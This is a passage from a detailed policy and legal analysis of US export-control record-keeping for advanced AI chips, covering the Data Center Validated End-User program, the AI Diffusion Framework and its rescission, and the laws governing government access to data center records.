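BIS created the program in 2007 and at first used it only for sites in China and India, most of them in the chip industry. The status does not expire, as BIS (2011) explained, but the government can revise, suspend or revoke it.

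Validated end-user status can save a great deal of paperwork. BIS expected that removing three chip plants in China from the program at the end of 2025 would lead to about 1,000 more licence applications a year, according to its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025). That is more than 300 per plant. A data center probably buys in fewer, larger lots, so it would benefit less from the saved paperwork than from certainty. A company planning a building for 50,000 chips would know before construction began that it could fill the building.

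The 2024 rule opened the program to data centers in any country to which exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The program covered the chips and other controlled equipment that a data center needed, but not military goods.

An approved company could use the items only at its "own facility". It could move them to another of its approved sites in the same country, but could not pass them to another company there. The older program also allowed a buyer to use items at any site under its "effective control", but BIS left those words out for data centers. A company that owned its chips but rented space for them would have had to ask whether the space counted as its own facility.

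### What an applicant had to disclose

Either the data center or its supplier could apply. The application went to a committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. The rule, as the Federal Register (2024) printed it, asked for:

- the company's names, ownership, subsidiaries and sites
- the controlled items it wanted and why it needed them
- its ties to governments, armed forces and organisations on two US lists of restricted parties
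- its current and potential customers
- physical and digital security at each site, and the rules for staff access
- an information security plan, which covered logging and monitoring, the response to incidents and, for a cloud provider, how it managed its tenants' access
- a technology control plan that described how much computing each intended use required
- its network, service providers, supply chain and export-compliance training

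The applicant also had to explain how its filing system would let it comply with the program's record-keeping rules.

Few companies would willingly show a foreign government a list of their potential customers, which is close to a sales plan. The rule excused an applicant from providing the list only if there was a "legal prohibition" or a similarly exceptional circumstance. A bank-secrecy law would presumably have qualified, but an ordinary confidentiality clause in a contract might not have.

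The computing figures may have been the most useful part of the file, because officials could compare them with later reports. If an applicant wrote that it would use 60 percent of its capacity for weather forecasting, then reported a year later that one AI developer was using 90 percent, officials would have had good reason to ask what had changed.

BIS explained the rule as requiring a supply-chain plan that would keep out "prohibited" technology and vendors, but the text that applicants had to follow required a plan that would keep out all equipment of Chinese origin, which could have included cables and cooling fans as well as servers. In January 2025 BIS narrowed this to specified equipment and asked only one class of applicant for customer lists, according to *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*.

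The rule treated the file's contents as "continuing representations" after approval, so if anything material changed, the company had to tell BIS promptly, without waiting for its next half-yearly report. The rule did not define "promptly" or specify whether a large new customer was a material change, so a cautious operator would have reported one.

BIS expected ten applications. It did not estimate how long these applications would take to prepare, and relied on an existing average of 29.4 minutes for export applications in general. That is too little time to write the cybersecurity plan, let alone the rest of the application. The law firm King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program* more plausibly described "a considerable application process". BIS did not invite comments before issuing the rule, because the export-control statute exempts such rules from that step, so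 data center operators had no opportunity to dispute the estimate beforehand.

### Promises from the host government

A data center that met every requirement could still have been denied approval because of its host country's government. BIS explained that the committee would consider whether the host country had given the United States assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology. An interested company's national government would "need to engage" the Commerce and State departments to provide these assurances.

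Two days before the rule took effect, BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) had said less firmly that the program "may include" such assurances. The regulation did not mention them. Under the regulation, the committee was to consider the host country's export controls and its support for international export-control agreements. An applicant who read only the regulation would not have known that it needed its government's help.

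There were practical reasons to involve the host government. US officials can't easily inspect a building abroad if local authorities object, even if the owner has agreed to it. A host government might also demand computing time for its own armed forces or forbid the company to disclose its customers, and the company could not credibly promise that the government wouldn't do either.

The assurances would have been another record, held by the two governments. The rule did not require the assurances to be written or made public, and it did not entitle the data center to a copy.

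### The approval letter

If the committee approved an application, BIS would send the company a letter listing the items it could receive and the conditions it had to meet. BIS said these conditions might require the company to bar people working for certain organisations or countries from its systems, admit US inspectors, or keep the computing power it sold to "entities or countries of concern" below a set limit.

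Some of these conditions would have required further records. An operator subject to a limit on computing power, for example, would have had to measure each relevant customer's use and know who owned the customer. The rule did not set the limit, so two data centers in the same city could have had different limits.

BIS would have published the names and locations of approved data centers in its regulations, but it did not commit to publishing the letters. An outsider could have learned that a company had approval, but not necessarily what the company had to do to keep it.

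### Before the first shipment

The exporter then had to get the data center to certify how it would use the items and comply with the program. A person with authority to bind the data center also had to sign a similar statement for the application, in which the company acknowledged the restrictions on use and agreed to keep records and allow on-site reviews.

The exporter had to keep the certification, and all its other records relating to the program, for five years under Part 762 of the Export Administration Regulations. BIS lists this duty among its paperwork requirements as the "Five Year Records Retention Period". Under section 762.6, the five years start from the latest of the export, any known re-export or diversion, and any other end to the transaction.

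If an exporter made a single shipment on 1 March 2025 and nothing further happened to the goods, it would have had to keep the file until 1 March 2030. If it made more shipments relying on the same certification, it would have been sensible to keep the certification for five years after the last one. This period began with the sale, whereas the two years in the cloud proposal began when an account closed or fell idle. The exporter could therefore have discarded its file while the data center was still using the chips.

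Exporters also had to give the data center written notice of what they shipped under the program. The two companies agreed beforehand on when the notices would arrive, and one notice could cover several shipments. Both companies had to keep the notices. BIS did not routinely receive them, but an inspector could have compared them with the data center's inventory. If the notices listed 8,000 chips and the inventory showed 7,500, the inspector would have known to look for the other 500.

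### Reports in July and January

The data center's own reports were due on 15 July, for January to June, and on 15 January, for the rest of the previous year. The company had about two weeks after the end of each period to prepare one. BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* listed four things to include:

1. the current inventory of eligible items received
2. when the items arrived and who received them
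3. how the data center was using its computing power
4. its current customers, with a description of each one's use

The words "as appropriate" came before this list, so it was unclear whether every report had to contain all four items. BIS's explanation described them as examples of information that an authorisation would specify, which suggested that the approval letter would determine what each report had to include. This let BIS ask more of a cloud provider with hundreds of tenants than of a company that used all its own chips, but nobody could tell from the regulation alone whether a report was complete.

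The same words might have helped a company barred by national law from naming its customers. The application form excused such a company from listing them, but the paragraph on reports had no similar exception.

The regulation also did not say how much detail a data center had to give about a customer's use. A customer that rented 20,000 H100 chips for six months could have passed the 10^26-operation threshold in BIS's proposed quarterly rule, but the data center could have written only "machine learning" and arguably described the use. The January 2024 cloud proposal, by contrast, would have required an estimate of the number of operations.

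The word "current" also made it unclear whether a report had to include customers that left before the period ended, such as one that rented those chips on 2 January and left on 20 June. The regulation required each report to "cover the period", which suggests that BIS wanted to know about such customers, but an operator could have read "current" to mean customers as of 30 June. The regulation did not require operators to list a reseller's customers, so if a reseller rented half the building, the report might have named only the reseller.

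It was similarly vague about the inventory, which a company could have reported as a total, a count for each type of chip or a list of serial numbers. An inspector could check a total by counting the chips in the racks, but would need serial numbers to tell whether they were the ones the company had reported.

The second reporting period ran from 30 June to 31 December, although the first had already included 30 June. The overlap was probably a drafting error, but anyone adding up deliveries from successive reports would have counted deliveries on 30 June twice.

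BIS asked companies to mail the reports to a specific room in Washington and to write "Data Center Authorization Validated End-user Report" on the package. The regulation provided no electronic alternative and did not require encryption. With its contents labeled on the outside, a package containing a list of chips and customers would have been an attractive target on its way from a place such as Abu Dhabi. The regulation also left unclear whether the report had to arrive by the 15th or only be mailed by then.

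### Separate reports from re-exporters

Some chips reach a data center from a third country, as when a server maker in Taiwan builds controlled chips into its machines and ships them to the Gulf. The EAR call this a re-export. A re-exporter using the program had to send BIS its own reports on the same two dates, giving the name and address of each data center it had supplied, the country, and the quantity, value and export classification of the items. BIS's explanation also mentioned intermediate recipients, but the regulation did not.

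These reports would have let BIS check a data center's inventory against information from another company. Companies that exported directly from the United States did not have to file them. BIS did not explain why, but US exporters generally declare controlled shipments through the government's Automated Export System, so a second report would have been partly redundant.

### Inspection on foreign soil

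Under the regulation, the government would review companies' records "on a periodic basis". Exporters, re-exporters and data centers had to allow a review whenever BIS asked, including on site. An on-site review could cover the certifications and everything in the half-yearly reports, so officials could presumably have counted chips and asked for evidence of how customers used them. The regulation did not set how often officials would visit or how much notice they would give.

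It is less certain that the evidence would still exist. The five-year rule in the VEU regulation named exporters and re-exporters. The data center promised to follow the program's record-keeping requirements and had to keep the shipment notices, but the regulation set no explicit period for keeping the logs behind the data center's descriptions of customers' use. The approval letter could have set one. If it did not, a company could have argued that it was free to delete the January logs after filing its July report.

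| Record | Company that held it | What BIS received |
|---|---|---|
| Application file | The applicant | The whole file, and material changes |
| Certification before first shipment | Exporter or re-exporter | A similar signed statement, with the application |
| Shipment notices | Supplier and data center | Nothing routinely |
| Chips held, and when and by whom received | Data center | Twice a year |
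| Customers and their use | Data center | A list and descriptions, twice a year |
| Logs behind those descriptions | Data center, for no stated period | Nothing routinely |
| Re-exports | Re-exporter | Twice a year |

The data center therefore kept the most important facts, its inventory and customer list, and BIS had a copy from each half-year. A company that later altered its files would have risked contradicting its own reports. But both copies came from the company, so a match would not have shown that the original was accurate. To check its accuracy, officials needed the suppliers' records or a visit. The arrangement also put foreign companies' customer lists in US government files, where the confidentiality rules for export records would have applied.

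The data center's operator would probably often be a foreign company with its files abroad, where a US subpoena might be hard to enforce. BIS's main leverage over such a company was its power to revoke the approved status. Suppliers could still have sold to the data center after revocation, but they would have needed licences again. That would have mattered a great deal to an operator waiting for its next 20,000 chips, but much less to one whose building was already full.

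If the United States stopped requiring licences for the data center's country, the conditions attached to the center's chips would end, but BIS could still review the records of chips that had arrived before the change.

### Whether BIS approved any data center

No data center is known to have received approval under this rule. BIS had committed to naming approved data centers in its regulations, so its official list is good evidence of whether any were approved. The version updated on 4 February 2025 lists only companies in China and India, all under the older program. BIS's September 2025 amendment removed three of those companies and added none.

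BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which took effect on 13 January 2025, revised the program 103 days after it opened and two days before the first half-yearly reports would have been due. To be approved under the October 2024 version, an applicant would have had to assemble its file, pass a review by four departments and involve its own government within those 103 days.

By July 2026, BIS also kept a separate list of approved entities in the United Arab Emirates, under a different part of the regulations. It listed the country's government agencies, including the defence ministry, and allowed them to receive advanced computing items without a licence.

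## Validated end users under the AI Diffusion Framework

Under the October 2024 program, BIS would have set each data center's limit on computing power in a letter that it did not promise to publish. The AI Diffusion Framework, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, put the limits in the regulations and based some of them on how much computing power a company owned worldwide.

At the start of the rule, BIS said that advanced AI models could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also said the same models could bring large economic and social benefits if approved companies used them under secure conditions. BIS therefore wanted advanced chips to spread abroad, but mainly to buyers whose security it could check.

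The framework required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. Companies based in 18 partner countries, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could receive them in those countries under a licence exception. BIS would normally have refused licences for China (including Macau) and other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country had a quota for 2025 to 2027, and BIS would normally have approved licences until the country reached it.

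BIS measured the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's maximum speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,800. It runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about the same at either precision. Using TPP therefore avoided the ambiguity about precision in BIS's proposed quarterly reports. The country quota of 790 million TPP equaled about 50,000 H100s.

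BIS planned to calculate each country's total from the licences it issued and to publish the running figure. Chips sent to validated end users would not count towards that total, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. BIS had to rely on the end users to count those chips.

### Universal and national approval

The framework split Data Center VEU status into Universal Validated End User (UVEU) and National Validated End User (NVEU) status.

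A company could apply to become a UVEU if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in the United States or a partner country. One approval let it build data centers anywhere except in embargoed countries. According to AGORA's copy of the rule, it could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. A US company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

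NVEU status was open to companies from any country that was not under embargo, but each approval covered only one country and had its own quota. The quota rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to 5.06 billion in 2027 (about 320,000 H100s).

BIS could attach conditions beyond the published ones to an NVEU's approval, depending on the location and its risks, but a UVEU's original approval could contain only the published conditions. The rule was inconsistent about the host government's role in an NVEU application. Under one provision, officials "may" seek assurances from that government, while another required an arrangement between the two governments for the applicant to be eligible.

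BIS wanted the owner of the chips to apply. If another company operated them, the operator needed its own approval of the same kind. An owner that rented space in another company's building might not have been able to vouch for the guards or the staff, so it had to name the other companies involved and get certifications or written assurances from them. The evidence for one approval could therefore be spread across several companies' files.

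### Checking a 7 percent limit

Suppose a US company with UVEU status owns 400,000 H100s, including 26,000 in Malaysia, which was not a partner country. In TPP, its share there is:

(26,000 × 15,800) ÷ (400,000 × 15,800) ≈ 411 million ÷ 6.3 billion = 6.5 percent

The company is under the limit. It then scraps 40,000 old chips in Texas without replacing them. Its total falls to 360,000, and the share in Malaysia rises to 7.2 percent although nothing has changed there.

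An inspector who counted every chip in the Malaysian building could not have told from that count whether the company had exceeded its limit. Checking the limit required an inventory of all the chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, including those in the United States. BIS had no licence records for most of the US chips, because a domestic sale is not an export. A company that wanted to put more chips in Malaysia also had a reason to leave scrapped US chips on its books, since a larger total raised the limit.

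The framework did not list the documents that would prove the share, but the company would have needed something like these:

| Fact | Evidence | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| 26,000 chips in Malaysia | Shipment notices, inspection on arrival, installation records | Suppliers and the local operator |
| 374,000 chips elsewhere | Purchase invoices and inventories for each site | The owner, its parents and its subsidiaries |
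| TPP of each chip | Model numbers and manufacturer's specifications | The owner and the chipmaker |
| 40,000 chips scrapped | Disposal records with serial numbers | The owner and its disposal contractor |

Model numbers matter because most large companies own more than one type of chip, and a newer chip with twice the TPP of an H100 uses up twice as much of the limit.

It is unclear whether the company in this example would have broken the rule. The rule prohibited a UVEU from transferring or installing more than 7 percent of its computing power in one country, but this company was under the limit when it installed its chips. The rule set measurement dates only for the requirement that US companies keep half their computing power in the United States.

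An NVEU's quota was simpler to check, because an inspector needed only the inventory in the country concerned. Chips that had failed or been sold did not count toward the quota, so the company still needed evidence of what had happened to them.

### The chip reports

Approved companies had to send the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) two sets of half-yearly reports. The revised section 748.15, reproduced in BIS's *Part 748*, kept the deadlines of 15 January and 15 July for a data center's report, which covered the inventory of items received, the dates they arrived and, for NVEUs only, a list of current customers. The guidelines in a new Supplement No. 10 added a "complete facility-specific chip accounting" for the company and all its parents and subsidiaries, due on 1 February and 1 August.

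The accounting was the report that would have let BIS check the percentages. It had to show how many chips of each type the company had bought, moved and installed, along with its total computing power and any losses, failures and resales. NVEUs had to submit it too, although their quotas did not depend on what they owned elsewhere.

The two reports could have differed. A company that installed 5,000 chips on 10 July would have left them out of the report for January to June but included them in the accounting due on 1 August. A US company also had to measure its domestic share on each reporting date, so it had to count its chips worldwide and send BIS the result the same day.

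A drafting error made the accounting harder to follow. One item covered the chips installed in every country except the embargoed ones "and countries not listed" as partners. Read literally, this left out Malaysia and every other country subject to the 7 percent limit. The next item covered a breakdown of computing power in all countries not under embargo, so BIS surely meant to include those countries in both, but the text did not clearly require the number of chips in each Malaysian building.

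A UVEU also had to give BIS 180 days' notice before the first shipment to a data center in a new location, and 60 days' notice before moving chips from one country to another. An NVEU that wanted to enter a new country had to apply again.

### Customers and what they ran

BIS asked for less information about customers than it had in October 2024. A UVEU did not have to list its customers in its application or its reports. An NVEU had to list them in both, but no longer had to describe what each customer used the chips for.

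The restrictions on use depended on information about the models being trained. The framework introduced a licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. Without permission, an approved company could not train such a model outside the United States and the partner countries, or rent out chips to train one for a company based outside them. It could fine-tune one if this took no more than 25 percent of the original training operations. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit would have been 5 × 10^25. To calculate the limit, a data center would have needed the original training total from the model's developer, which might have been another company.

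Customers could freely use the chips to run finished models, so a cloud operator had to distinguish that use from training, which it cannot do from a rental record. The guidelines required approved companies to log how their systems were used. These logs would have helped, but the rule did not specify what they had to include about a customer's work.

Companies that received chips under the licence exception for partner countries did not need VEU status, but they had to sign a similar promise. They needed BIS's permission to rent out those chips to train a controlled model for a company based outside the partner group. BIS also added a "red flag" to its export guidance for any provider that helped train such a model for such a company. The provider should ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to. The red flag included no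 instruction to record the answer.

### Ownership, security and incidents

Approved companies had to report joint ventures and other cooperation with companies from embargoed countries, and any shares or debt that such companies held in them. Approved companies listed on a stock exchange in a partner country or the United States did not have to report stakes below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. For a company worth $500 billion, $1 million is 0.0002 percent. Shares are often registered in the name of a broker or fund, so a large listed company would have had trouble identifying every stake it had to report.

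Validated end users' data centers had to meet standards consistent with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security level for commercial cloud services that handle unclassified federal data. Core server areas could have no windows, and each data center needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance with the security standards every year. The company had to make the certificate available to BIS, but the rule did not require it to send one each year.

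The personnel rules would have created more files, because companies had to check staff with unescorted access against sanctions lists and examine whether they had worked for governments, armed forces or companies in embargoed countries. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to comply with the main security, cybersecurity and personnel conditions, including the usage log condition.

The company and its chip supplier had to track shipments with a documented chain of custody, inspect the chips on arrival, and report theft, loss or tampering to BIS within 30 days. The company also had to notify BIS if it failed to meet any of the requirements, but the rule set no deadline for that notice.

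### Five years of records

The October 2024 rule required exporters to keep records for five years but set no retention period for a data center's own logs. Supplement No. 10 required approved companies to keep "all records in conjunction with these conditions" for five years. This would have covered inventories, ownership checks, security assessments and, very probably, the usage logs. It was the most useful change for anyone later checking a company's reports.

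The supplement did not specify when the five years began. A company might have counted from the date of each record and deleted a log from 1 March 2026 on 1 March 2031, while BIS might have argued that the period ran from the end of the approval.

BIS could request these records at any time, audit them and inspect the data centers. Companies that refused could lose their approval. The certification before the first shipment, the shipment notices, the re-exporters' reports and the duty to tell BIS about material changes all continued as before. The main changes were:

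| Matter | October 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on computing power | Possible condition in an approval letter | Published percentages for UVEUs and quotas for NVEUs |
| New data centers | No general notice period | 180 days' notice for UVEUs; NVEUs need an approval for each country |
| Moving chips | To the company's own approved sites in the same country | Also to its approved sites in other countries |
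| Ties to governments and armed forces in the application | Any country | Embargoed countries |
| Chinese equipment | Plan to exclude all of it | Plan to exclude specified types |
| Customers in the application | Every applicant | NVEUs only |
| Customers in half-yearly reports | List, with each one's use | List from NVEUs only |
| Overall use of computing power, and who received the items | In half-yearly reports | Dropped |
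| Second reporting period | Began on 30 June | Began on 1 July |
| Worldwide chip accounting | None | 1 February and 1 August |
| Evidence of chip location | No specific method | NVEU applicants explain how they can verify it |
| Outside security assessment | None specified | Every year |
| End user's own records | No stated period | Five years |

The location evidence could come from signals between the chips and nearby secure servers, as the Future of Life Institute had suggested for BIS's quarterly reports.

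### Small orders

A licence exception let buyers receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without VEU status or a licence. The limit covered everything a buyer received under the exception from all suppliers, so a supplier could not tell from its own sales records whether a buyer had reached it. The buyer had to certify that it had not reached the limit, and to email BIS when it did.

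The seller had to email BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipment. It also had to notify BIS before sending a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. For these small orders, the buyer, the seller and the government would all have held part of the record. The buyer had to add up what it received from competing suppliers. BIS could not have checked that total from the certifications alone, because their standard wording did not include the number of chips.

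### Objections to the framework

Nvidia opposed the framework when BIS announced it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Morrison Foerster recalled protests from industry, US partners and allies over its impact. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) received 67 public comments. The widely known protests were more about access to chips than about paperwork, but the two were connected because a company's nationality also determined how much it had to disclose.

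Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the partner list. A German cloud company could have become a UVEU without sending the US government its customer list. A Polish competitor could have applied only for NVEU status, which required sending that list with the application and then twice a year. The Polish company could reasonably have seen this as unfair treatment of an ally.

BIS's general reasoning partly explains why it would have received customer names from some companies but not others. It wanted assurance about companies in places where it saw a greater risk that chips or computing power would reach an adversary, and a customer list can reveal a Chinese company renting through an intermediary. But a German company and a Malaysian company could have served the same customer from data centers in Malaysia, and BIS would have received the customer's name only from the Malaysian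 company.

BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule so that they could study it and comment. The delay somewhat helped companies that had to build a worldwide inventory, though the rule had already taken effect when the comment period began.

### From non-enforcement to rescission

On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and that BIS would not enforce it. Its press release called the policies behind the framework "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The department wrote that it had "announced" a rescission in the web version of the release and "initiated" one in the PDF.

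The difference mattered because the department had not yet repealed anything. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was a rule that the department had to submit to Congress. GAO's decision of 12 May, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), concluded that the non-enforcement policy was such a rule. It also found that the framework remained legally in effect, but that its licensing and reporting duties no longer operated in practice.

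The department argued that it was only explaining how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO replied that officials who never enforce a duty against anyone have in effect removed it. It compared this to a case earlier that year in which a regulator stopped requiring certain credit unions to report their income from overdraft fees. GAO had treated that as a substantial change too, because dropping a reporting duty can alter how companies behave.

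The department sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but had withdrawn it by 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The rule would have removed parts of the framework and created a simpler system for sending AI technology abroad.

The delay also cast doubt on an existing licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies, including their operations in other countries. The framework had moved that requirement into a part of the regulations that BIS then said it would not enforce. Companies asked whether the requirement still applied. BIS told them that it did, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

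The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the framework in its rule of 19 November 2026, 22 months after the framework took effect. In that rule, the bureau said it had never enforced the framework.

### The VEU text in late 2026

The code of regulations contained the January 2025 wording until November 2026. That wording was in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) copy of section 748.15 in May, and the bureau's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* was still there in late August. A company reading the code that summer would have found filing dates, quotas and a five-year retention period that BIS had promised to ignore.

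The November rule amended Part 748 and ended the UVEU and NVEU system, but it is less clear what text replaced it. BIS said it was rescinding the framework's changes, which would suggest a return to the October 2024 version, but Gayed reported that the whole data center program had been removed. The difference matters little to exporters for now, because they could use the program only to supply a company that BIS had approved.

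No company is known to have become a UVEU or an NVEU. Approval was possible, since BIS had made the new authorisations available in January 2025 and aimed to decide complete UVEU applications within 30 days. BIS's published list includes no data centers, but this is slightly weaker evidence than it was for the October program, because the framework let an approved company use its letter before BIS updated the list. Still, a company approved in early 2025 should eventually have appeared on the list, and BIS's amendment that September added no companies.

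There is also no sign that any company filed a chip accounting. The first would have been due on 1 August 2025, more than two months after BIS stopped enforcing the framework. If BIS holds any records from the framework, they are more likely to be emails about small orders, because exporters could use the exception for those orders from January 2025. BIS has published no figures on the exception's use.

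### Record duties in later chip rules

On the day it announced the rescission, BIS issued guidance on preventing the diversion of AI chips, a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, and a warning about Chinese chips, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The policy statement relied on existing controls that apply when a company knows of a prohibited use, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Such controls give a company good reason to check its customers and keep the results, but they don't require it to send BIS a regular inventory.

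In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security changed how it reviews licence applications for certain chips going to China and Macau (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers receive for use in the United States. The rule also requires the buyer to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

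This limit is much easier to check than the framework's 7 percent limit. The seller can calculate it from its own sales records, product by product, without knowing how many chips its customers have scrapped. BIS has fewer ways to check the buyer's customer files, which will often be in China.

The November 2026 rule applies more broadly to data centers. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere if the supplier knows that the center will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, an embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The threshold covers computing power at one data center or at several that are linked to work as one.

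Suppose a data center in Thailand rents 500 H100s to a Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen, and 300 to a company in Hong Kong. Neither customer reaches the threshold alone, but the rule appears to count them together, and 800 H100s come to about 12.6 million TPP. To tell whether it has reached the threshold, the operator needs current records of each customer's ultimate parent and how much computing power each customer can use. It also needs to know what some customers use the chips for, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

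The operator has to keep checking its customers after the chips arrive. If it later provides more than the threshold to such customers, it needs a licence. Data centers that were already doing so when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. An operator that applies for a licence gives BIS information about the arrangement, but one that stays below the threshold keeps its customer checks in its own files.

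The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Sales to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter, re-exporter or other party transferring the chips reports to BIS. The US company in the earlier example could therefore receive chips in Malaysia without proving its worldwide share, but its supplier would have to report.

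## Legal limits on obtaining, sharing and disclosing the records

Officials need a legal way to get the customer checks that a data center keeps under the November 2026 rule. Once a chip supplier reports a shipment to BIS, other laws determine who else may read the report. Congress passed most of these laws long before anyone trained large AI models, so it is often unclear how they apply.

### Cloud customers and the Stored Communications Act

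Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a company that offers the public computer storage or processing over a network may not knowingly give a government agency records about a customer unless an exception applies. The Act very probably covers IaaS providers. The main exceptions are the customer's consent, an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, and certain kinds of legal process.

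The legal process investigators use depends on the type of record. With a subpoena authorised by statute, they can get a customer's name, address, payment details, session times and temporary network addresses. For other account records they need a warrant or a court order, and to get the order they must show that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. For files the customer stores with the provider, such as model weights, investigators generally get a warrant.

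Under the January 2024 cloud proposal, investigators could have used a subpoena to get the name, card number and log of IP addresses from a customer's identity file. They would probably have needed a court order for beneficial owners, passport copies and a provider's notes on why it accepted a suspicious address, because the act's list of what a subpoena can obtain doesn't include them. Officials could have obtained an order in a hacking case, but not merely to find out which foreign companies were training large models, because there would have been no crime to investigate.

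The Bureau of Industry and Security expected investigators to use legal process to get the identity files, so the duty to keep them did not conflict with the act. The proposed reports on training runs are harder to reconcile with the act, because providers would have had to send customers' details to the Commerce Department without a subpoena or court order, and the act has no exception for reports that a regulation requires. By contrast, the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 lets banks hand over records that a federal statute, or a rule made under one, requires them to report.

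BIS could have answered that its proposal was based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That statute lets the president require reports on the transactions it covers, and it shields companies from liability for what they do in good faith to comply. A court would have had to decide whether this general power overrode the specific ban in the Stored Communications Act. Providers could have avoided the dispute by making consent to the reports a condition of every contract.

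BIS's summary of the 2021 comments mentions European and Californian privacy law but not the Stored Communications Act. Many of those commenters wanted to make law enforcement's work easier and asked for rules that would restore access to data held by domain name registries and registrars, which European law had made harder to get. BIS added the training reports later, so none of the commenters could have objected to them.

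The cloud proposal concerned foreign customers, whom the act probably protects too. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), a federal appeals court held that the act protects foreign citizens, at least when the provider stores the data in the United States. The court did not decide whether the act applies to data stored abroad, which would matter to a US cloud company reporting on the customers of its data center in Malaysia.

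The act restricts the disclosure of account records to governments but not to other companies. Members of the proposed industry consortium could therefore have shared signs of abuse with each other, but a test environment run by the government would have again raised the problem of disclosure to a government.

The act could also affect BIS's surveys, which override private confidentiality agreements but not an act of Congress. If BIS asked a cloud provider which AI developers rented its chips, the provider could insist on a subpoena. BIS could avoid the issue by asking the developers themselves, because the act doesn't limit what customers reveal about their own business.

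### Keeping records and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, including searches of business records. A duty to keep records is fairly safe from a Fourth Amendment challenge because the Supreme Court, in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), upheld rules that made banks identify customers and keep copies of cheques. The Court reasoned that keeping the records was not itself a search, since the government could see them only through existing legal process. The same reasoning would support the two-year retention period in the cloud proposal and the five-year periods in the export rules.

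The Court also upheld a duty to report domestic cash transactions above $10,000, partly because the reports were limited in content and related to a purpose Congress had identified. Justice Lewis Powell, who voted with the majority, warned that significantly extending the reporting requirement would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs.

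The cloud proposal's training reports would have gone further than the bank reports. They would have included four years of security incidents, and the president rather than Congress decided to require the reports. But a contract for 20,000 chips reveals much less about someone's private life than a bank statement does. No court had reason to consider these points, because the proposal never became a rule.

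### Inspecting records on demand

The Supreme Court has been stricter about inspections. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest registers for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could face six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down the inspection requirement by five votes to four. It held that a business must have a chance to get a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge, to review the demand before it can be punished for refusing. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the registers.

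The Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries. In *Patel* it said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. AI developers and cloud providers, which generally need no federal licence to operate, would be hard to fit into that group. The Defense Production Act (DPA) allows inspections of premises, but if BIS officials arrived unannounced at a US developer's office, the developer could probably refuse them entry until a court had considered the matter.

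The survey regulations on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Industrial Base Surveys* page are mostly consistent with this principle, because a judge decides whether to enforce a subpoena against a company that ignores a survey. But the regulations also make it a crime to wilfully ignore a survey, even before BIS has issued a subpoena. A company could argue that this has the same flaw as the hotel ordinance. The government could reply that a survey gives the company weeks to go to court, while a hotel clerk had to decide on the spot. The government's argument seems stronger, though it is untested for BIS surveys.

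The law is less clear for export records. The *Enforcement* section of the Export Control Reform Act (section 1761) lets the Commerce Department "require, inspect, and obtain" records from anyone subject to the act. It lists subpoenas separately, which suggests that officials can inspect without one. An exporter could cite *Patel* if officials demanded on the spot the records it must keep for five years. The government might reply that trade in controlled goods is closely regulated, or that the exporter accepted inspections when it chose to use the validated end-user program.

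Validated end users would have had a weaker case, because they agreed to on-site reviews in their applications. A foreign company with a data center abroad might have had no Fourth Amendment claim and had to rely on local law instead. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by US agents.

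### Asking before the records are gone

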